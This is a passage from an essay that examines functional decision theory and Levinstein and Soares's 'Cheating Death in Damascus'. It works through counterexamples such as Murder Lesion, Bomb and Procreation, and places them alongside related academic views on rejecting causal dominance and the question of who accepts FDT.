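Lu then compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches her as she runs up, she should use it, as CDT recommends. If he makes his prediction when she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget gives her a scar and no benefit. He suspects that people who would buy Ahmed's coin are imagining the first goalkeeper. But if the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget score about half the time, compared with 1% of the time for those who don't. Someone who would buy the coin will want the gadget too, so the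 comparison restates the disagreement.

### Murder Lesion

Levinstein and Soares discuss Murder Lesion because it looks like a counterexample to FDT. The agent is aiming a gun at a despot, and hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

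If she ignores the correlation, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10, or 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so under EDT shooting is worth about −16.7, and she should not shoot. On Joyce's account, a follower of CDT deliberates until she is 25% confident that she has the lesion. Both options are then worth 0, and she may take either.

Levinstein and Soares say that she will shoot with a probability of 25% however strong the correlation is, but this is right only when the correlation is nearly perfect. With the original rates, 25% confidence that she has the lesion corresponds to about a 32% probability of shooting. But their objection does not depend on the exact number. With a nearly perfect correlation, she loses 7.5 on average, while people who never shoot lose nothing.

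They say the case is underspecified for FDT. No lesion can change a fixed function's output, so the description also needs to specify how the lesion and FDT together produce the act. In the version they work out, everyone has one of two built-in algorithms. One shoots automatically with probability y, and the other abstains automatically with probability y. Otherwise, both follow FDT. The probability of having the shooting algorithm is x for people with the lesion and 1 − x for people without it.

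In this version, FDT controls the act with probability 1 − y, whether or not the agent has the lesion. When FDT controls the act, she is no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion, so shooting is worth 2. If FDT outputs "shoot", her expected utility therefore rises by 2(1 − y). This is positive as long as FDT has some chance of controlling the act, so FDT recommends shooting.

Levinstein and Soares do not compare this model with the original shooting rates. The following calculation uses only their definitions, but it is not theirs.

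| FDT's output | Shooting rate with the lesion | Shooting rate without it | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 1 − y + xy | 1 − xy | 2 − y |
| Abstain | xy | y − xy | y |

The original rates, 80% and 10%, add up to 0.9. If FDT recommends shooting, y would have to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. If it recommends abstaining, y is 0.9 and x is 8/9. The original rates therefore fit only agents for whom FDT recommends abstaining, but in this model it recommends shooting. With the same x and y, agents for whom it recommended shooting would shoot 90% of the time with the lesion and 20% of the time without it.

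This is not a contradiction, because the original rates describe a population whose members need not follow FDT. But it means that Fiona cannot assume those rates describe agents like herself, and that Levinstein and Soares have solved a variant of the case.

With these values, FDT's followers get −3.8 on average. They would get −4.0 if FDT recommended abstaining, and people who never shoot get 0. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that agents who shoot may do worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. That is a reasonable answer, but causal decision theorists give the same one to explain why two-boxers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares had also just criticized CDT for doing predictably worse than a policy of never shooting.

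### Bomb

The best-known counterexample to FDT comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which directs it at Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴), and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

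An agent who chooses a policy before the prediction will almost certainly lose $100 if her policy is to take Right. If her policy is to take Left, the Left box will almost certainly be empty and she will keep her $100, but she has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more to her than about $10²⁶. An agent already in front of the boxes can see the bomb, so taking Left means certain death and taking Right means losing $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if her algorithm's output were "Left", the simulation's output would have been "Left" too, and the Left box would be empty.

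MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that every decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act with the highest utility. One objection is that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

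Demski replied that agents should judge choices by the prior odds, the probabilities that define the problem before anyone looks in the boxes. By those odds, agents who take Left almost always do better. In his view, an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet foolish. He also thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and in Bomb that account includes all the agents who found Left empty.

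MacAskill had objected that this standard would have people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. It seems she should still choose avocado, because her prior favored it. Demski answered that the prior is used to rank whole policies, and a policy can respond to evidence. "Choose whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "choose avocado whatever happens". The best policy usually agrees with ordinary learning from evidence, and departs from it only in cases like Bomb, where the agent's response to the evidence helps determine what evidence she gets.

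The MIRI employee who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper also replied, speaking only for himself. He imagined a good predictor offering an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 if she calls it correctly and loses $1 if she doesn't. The predictor pays out only if he predicts that she would pay if she lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has lost should keep her dollar. But someone who would keep it never wins the $2, while someone who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. He compared MacAskill's objection to calling the passengers of a crashed plane fools for having boarded. He also admitted that the step from considering what one's act causes to considering everything that depends on one's algorithm "does need justification", and that the case for it had been less compelling than he would like.

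The gambler and the passengers are imperfect comparisons, because they chose before they knew the result and can no longer change anything, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right. The coin bet is closer, since there too the agent acts after learning that she has lost. The bet shows that agents who would break Guaranteed Payoffs can profit. MacAskill could accept that and still deny that paying is rational once the agent has lost.

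Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill does not say what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty box, it takes Left. The real agent sees a bomb, so she knows that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so FDT would also recommend Right. The case counts against FDT only if the simulation sees a bomb too. But then the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation, and if she cares only about herself, she has a reason to take Right, because her choice matters to her only if she is real.

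Levinstein and Soares do not discuss Bomb, but their formula, applied as they apply it in XOR Blackmail, leads to Left, because it still gives weight to states that the agent's observations rule out. If D is the disutility of burning to death, the results are:

- U(Left) = −D / 10²⁴
- U(Right) = −100

They also cannot say that the dependence is unclear, because the predictor runs a simulation, and they think the dependence is clearest in cases of that kind.

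Levinstein and Soares could amend FDT's formula so that, after intervening on her algorithm, the agent counts only states that fit what she has seen. She would then take Right in Bomb. But in XOR Blackmail she would pay the blackmailer for the same reason a follower of EDT does, the verdict they wanted to avoid.

A different amendment would have the agent update on her observations first, then hold them fixed while she supposes different outputs. She would then take Right in Bomb and refuse to pay the blackmailer, but she would still climb Olympus, because she has not seen where Death is. Levinstein and Soares do not propose this rule, but it seems consistent with their main examples. Bomb therefore counts more against the theory as they wrote it than against the verdicts they argue from.

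### Do FDT's followers gain more utility?

Levinstein and Soares say that agents who follow FDT do better than those who follow CDT or EDT when accurate predictors are present. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and judge a decision theory mainly by how much utility its followers achieve. Schwarz replies that the result depends on what one compares. If two agents already face a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret, the one who follows CDT pays and does far better than the one who follows FDT. FDT does better only if the comparison includes how often each agent gets blackmailed. He grants that such effects matter to an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, but he does not think they settle which act is rational.

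His case Procreation is meant to show that FDT can do badly even when we compare whole lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a follower of CDT has none and is happier.

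Schwarz aimed this at Yudkowsky and Soares. It applies to Levinstein and Soares too if the father had the same relevant beliefs and values, since his algorithm would then have had the same inputs. One reader objected in 2022 that the father's existence did not depend on his own choice, so he would have decided against children and the story could not have happened. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe his father's choice was the same. The father might also have had the same belief about his own father.

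Another reader thought the comparison was unequal because the follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, whereas the follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. But both agents already exist, and they differ only in whether they treat their existence as settled. Procreation therefore raises the same issue as Bomb, and an agent who treated observed facts as settled would not have children.

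Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that "depends" can mean several things. If it includes evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do better. If it refers to how the outcome would change if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on a box whose contents the agent cannot affect.

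Schwarz later added a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). A demon finds out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes in that problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem. People who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, in which a demon rewards the opposite disposition.

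Newcomb's Revenge does differ, because its payoff depends on what the agent would do in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes it for that reason. But an agent who wants to do well in life has no obvious reason to ignore such problems, unless they are rare. A reader argued to Schwarz that demons who punish one-boxers are rare, whereas people often reward others they judge trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cooperation may not have the payoffs of a Newcomb problem.

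Levinstein and Soares's argument depends less on this dispute, because readers who agree with their verdict on Olympus don't need a general claim about who gains more utility.

### Acts, dispositions and commitments

MacAskill thinks much of FDT's appeal comes from confusing the question of which act is right with the question of what sort of agent to be. He proposes a global version of CDT that evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else separately, each by its own causal consequences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because others can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. He accepts that such a person sometimes acts irrationally because of her rational disposition.

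In Death on Olympus, this view would say that being disposed to climb was good before Death made his prediction, but that going to a city is the right act once he has made it. Levinstein and Soares would not be satisfied, since they state in a note that FDT tells the agent which act to perform. Demski also thought that the separation left an important asymmetry. Followers of CDT or EDT who could choose a procedure for their later decisions would often choose FDT over their own theory, while followers of FDT would keep theirs. MacAskill answers that the best procedure depends on the world, since nobody should want to be a follower of FDT in a world where people burned them at the stake.

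In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up the claim that they are rational choices, suggesting that FDT describes how to cooperate with one's past self. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, if one could. Schmied generalizes this into a single commitment, which people should make as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made this commitment takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to an earlier self who accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid a small cost. Critics can agree that the commitment was worth making and still call the act irrational.

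This makes the verdict on Bomb easier to understand, but it changes what Levinstein and Soares were claiming. They wanted to show that climbing Olympus is the rational act, even for someone who has never committed herself to anything. Their theory also covers predictions from before the agent's birth, which no commitment of hers could have caused. Schmied acknowledges that his approach still needs an account of the right counterfactuals. He does not think the approach succeeds, because he doubts that anyone can avoid the metaphysical questions, and he considers FDT's supporters closer to the truth.

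He does call the general commitment tautologically good, but Schwarz gives a reason to doubt that. Schwarz agrees that someone who knows she is about to face Newcomb's problem should, if she can, bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction. When she later took one box, she would be carrying out her plan rather than making a new decision. But if she doesn't know which problems lie ahead, binding herself could cost her $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so whether she should bind herself depends on which kind of demon she is more likely to meet.

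## Did the paper change academic decision theory?

*Cheating Death in Damascus* put FDT into a leading journal, where other academics could cite it and argue with it. Kocurek does both at length but remains a causal decision theorist, and according to one critic, Levinstein himself does not accept FDT. The paper's most general claim, that a causally dominated act can be rational, has more support than FDT itself, but its defenders seem to have reached it independently of Levinstein and Soares.

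### Two publication histories

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and advised the journal to accept a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought it made a significant point but was unclear, was poorly argued in places, and took too little account of earlier work. He denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

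Levinstein and Soares's paper, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, avoids several of these faults. Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention David Gauthier or Justin Fisher, who had proposed similar theories for similar reasons. Levinstein and Soares cite Gauthier, as well as Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, who had both argued for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

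Levinstein and Soares also treat the rival theories more carefully than Yudkowsky and Soares did. Schwarz objected that Yudkowsky and Soares discussed only Pearl's version of CDT, which he considers sketchy. They had also faulted EDT over simple medical cases without answering Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Levinstein and Soares work through Joyce's and Arntzenius's accounts of deliberation, and their main examples, Death on Olympus and XOR Blackmail, leave defenders of CDT and EDT fewer replies of this kind.

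Schwarz also complained that in much of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the agent seems to ask what would happen if she took one box. Many causal decision theorists already define expected utility that way, so FDT would be a special case of CDT with unusual views about the word "would". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supports this account of CDT in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, where he finds that CDT's founders all either defined it by what would happen if the agent acted or accepted such a definition. Levinstein and Soares are clearer about how FDT differs from CDT, since they tell the agent to intervene on her algorithm rather than her act.

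Some of the complaints apply to the published paper too. Levinstein and Soares have no theory of impossible suppositions, and they argue mainly from verdicts about examples. Schwarz pointed out that standard decision theories also rest on representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler requirements on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could adapt Joyce's theorem for CDT to FDT. But that theorem assumes that when an agent supposes an act, her credences stay coherent and she performs the act under that supposition. Kocurek's two sets of symbols may satisfy the first assumption. The second still fails in XOR Blackmail, because if the house has termites and Fiona's algorithm outputs "pay", no letter comes and she pays nothing.

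### Dominated acts without FDT

Spencer and Wells had already argued in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) that a causally dominated act can be rational, though they defended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

In Spencer and Wells's main example, the Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses a white or a black button and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has put the money in the box he expects her not to choose. She gets an extra $5 if she presses with her right hand, but he predicts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed presses with only 50%. Wherever the money is, pressing either button right-handed pays $5 more than pressing it left-handed, so both left-handed options are causally dominated. But people who use their left hand average $50, compared with $15 for those who use their right. Spencer and Wells think the agent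 should use her left hand.

Spencer and Wells give two reasons for treating Newcomb's problem differently from the Semi-Frustrater. The first is that a standard can guide an agent only if she can know that some option meets it, and could still know this supposing she chooses that option. A two-boxer can know what she will choose and still know that it pays more than the alternative, whereas an agent who settles on a right-handed press expects that the other button would have paid more. The second is that one-boxers are richer because they choose in rooms containing more than a million dollars, while two-boxers choose in rooms containing $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrater everyone chooses in a room containing $105, so better rooms cannot explain why left-handers do better.

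Spencer and Wells do not discuss Olympus, but Carl is in the same unstable position there, so their principle does not forbid climbing. Their point about rooms is harder to apply. The best available payoff is 1,000 wherever Death is. But if Death is on the mountain, either city is worth 1,000 and climbing is worth 500, whereas if Death is in a city, only the other city is worth anything. Climbers therefore have better options to choose from, as one-boxers do.

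If Spencer and Wells are right, someone can agree that Fiona should climb and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the Death cases need not lead to one-boxing in the way Levinstein and Soares hoped.

Both papers draw on Ahmed's "Dicing with Death." Levinstein and Soares took Random Coin from it, and Spencer and Wells say it especially inspired a related case, the Frustrater, in which an agent can take $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100. Spencer and Wells do not cite Levinstein and Soares, and they thank a reading group that met in 2015, two years before the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

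Two issues before Levinstein and Soares's paper, the *Journal of Philosophy* published another argument that dominated acts can be rational. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, credits Spencer and Wells with the Semi-Frustrater and does not mention Levinstein and Soares. He wants an agent to consider how much each act would improve on its alternatives, including what choosing the act would tell her about this. His measure of her reason to prefer A to B is:

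N(A, B) = I_A(A, B) − I_B(B, A)

Here I_A(A, B) is how much better she would expect A to be than B if she had chosen A, and I_B(B, A) is how much better she would expect B to be than A if she had chosen B. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whichever she chooses, so N is 1,000 − (−1,000) = 2,000, and she takes both boxes.

On this measure she always has some reason to prefer a dominating act to the act it dominates. But when there are more than two options, her reasons can form a cycle, and Gallow tells her to give priority to the strongest. In his version of the Semi-Frustrater, the predictor always foresees a left-handed choice and leaves that box empty. She can pay a small fee, say $1, to choose with her right hand, which the predictor gets right only half the time. Her reason to prefer the white box right-handed to the black box left-handed has a strength of 98. Her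 reason to prefer the black box left-handed to the black box right-handed is the saved fee, and its strength is only 2. The same holds with the colours reversed, and the four preferences form a cycle. If she gives priority to the stronger ones, she pays the dollar, although paying is dominated.

Gallow does not apply his theory to Death on Olympus, but it appears to recommend going to a city, as CDT does, even though it allows some dominated acts. If Carl goes to Aleppo, he expects to do 1 better than he would have done on Olympus. If he climbs, he expects to do 500 worse than he would have done in Aleppo. N(Aleppo, Olympus) is therefore 1 − (−500), or 501. The figure for Damascus is the same, and the two cities tie. There is no cycle, so nothing outweighs Carl's reasons against climbing.

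Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* restricts dominance for a different reason. It starts from cases that Ahmed published in 2013 and 2014. In one of them, an agent bets on whether the past and the laws of nature rule out her raising her arm, and she is certain that they determine everything she does.

| Agent's choice | They rule out raising it | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
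| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, and she cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises her arm, the past and the laws did not rule that out, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, they did rule out raising it, and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

His explanation is that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible given the facts her decision does not affect. This gives the same answers as EDT if she is certain that those facts determine her choice, and the same answers as CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average. On this view, a dominance argument works only if assuming that one act or the other is possible leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged.

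Kment therefore has no single answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she thinks those facts make one choice 99.99% likely without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. This jump is much like the one MacAskill found arbitrary in FDT, but Kment replies that it is to be expected. If she is certain that her choice is determined, then assuming that one-boxing is possible means assuming that she will one-box, and so that the box is probably full. Without determinism, she can assume that one-boxing is possible without assuming anything about what is in the box.

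Kment cites work from 2022, so he wrote after Levinstein and Soares, but his argument comes from Ahmed. He lists other troublesome cases for CDT from Egan, Ahmed, Spencer, and Spencer and Wells, but not Death on Olympus.

None of these philosophers needs subjunctive dependence or asks what a fixed function would have returned. Their views also lead to different choices, though all the verdicts on Olympus except FDT's are inferences from the theories.

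| View | Newcomb's problem | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | One box | Climb |
| Spencer and Wells | Two boxes | Climbing is not forbidden |
| Gallow | Two boxes | Go to a city |
| Kment | Depends on whether she thinks her choice is determined | Depends on the same thing |

Rejecting causal dominance therefore does not commit anyone to FDT, or even to climbing the mountain.

### What Levinstein wrote in 2024

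In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, a paper about what is wrong with EDT, Yoaav Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) list *Cheating Death in Damascus* among the defences of one-boxing. Since Levinstein co-wrote both papers, the citation is little evidence of the earlier one's influence on other people.

The title comes from Lewis's complaint that EDT, in managing the news, treats the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis but think that Newcomb's problem does not prove his point, since a theory can recommend taking one box for reasons other than managing the news. Their examples include FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life.

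They therefore offer a new case, Torture. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before either happens, he goes through two rounds in a cell and forgets each one afterwards. In each round a light flashes. Normally, it has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads and a 90% chance of being red if it landed tails. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later flash is red too. He is certain that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red, and he now sees red.

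If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the two flashes must be either red and red or green and red. Torture is 90% likely given red and red, but only 50% likely given green and red, because those flashes cancel out. Paying therefore lowers his confidence. In a more exact version, where no two flashes look alike, his confidence falls from 90% to about 86.7%. According to EDT, he should pay, although paying cannot change the coin. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. They only see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence that they will be tortured.

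CDT and FDT both recommend that John keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports the same charge against EDT, but that Torture is the stronger case because it needs no exotic predictor and John tampers with the signal himself. Levinstein had therefore come to prefer a different counterexample to EDT than the one he used with Soares.

The paper is neutral about FDT itself. Isaacs and Levinstein write that "whatever the merits or demerits" of the theory, it does not manage the news as EDT does, because its formula has the same form as CDT's. They expect causal decision theorists to object to FDT's verdicts, its counterfactuals and perhaps its metaphysics, and they do not answer these objections. They call CDT and EDT the most prominent positions.

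They also doubt that intuitions about individual cases can settle much, because each theory does best by its own measure. They think the strongest argument against a theory makes that measure look foolish. Torture arguably does this to EDT. Death on Olympus less clearly does it to CDT, because a causal decision theorist can still point out that climbing is dominated.

### Who accepts FDT?

In his June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog originally wrote that only one academic decision theorist accepts FDT, meaning Levinstein. He then corrected the essay to say that Levinstein does not accept the theory and that the number is "literally zero".

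He gives no source for the correction and does not say whether Levinstein changed his mind. The correction fits the 2024 paper, which describes what functional decision theorists believe without saying that its authors are functional decision theorists. But a paper about EDT did not need to endorse or reject FDT, so its neutrality is weak evidence of what Levinstein thinks.

The figure of zero is also an opponent's impression, not a survey result. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should distrust a view that nearly all the experts reject after long consideration, and says that philosophers have written papers explaining why they reject this one. However, Kocurek's detailed response tries to repair FDT's foundations, and the best-known critiques, by Schwarz and MacAskill, appeared online, not in journals. Spencer and Wells do not discuss FDT, and neither does Gallow in his paper on managing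 the news. This shows that they could write their papers without it, not that they considered it and found it wrong.

One reader objected to the essay's count of experts. The reader said that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work outside universities, in AI companies and independent research organizations, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT, but named nobody. The essay's claim and the reader's could both be true, because the essay's is about academic decision theorists and the reader's is about a wider group. Accepting "some version" of FDT also need not mean accepting Levinstein and Soares's, since even sympathetic writers such as Schmied have changed what the theory claims.
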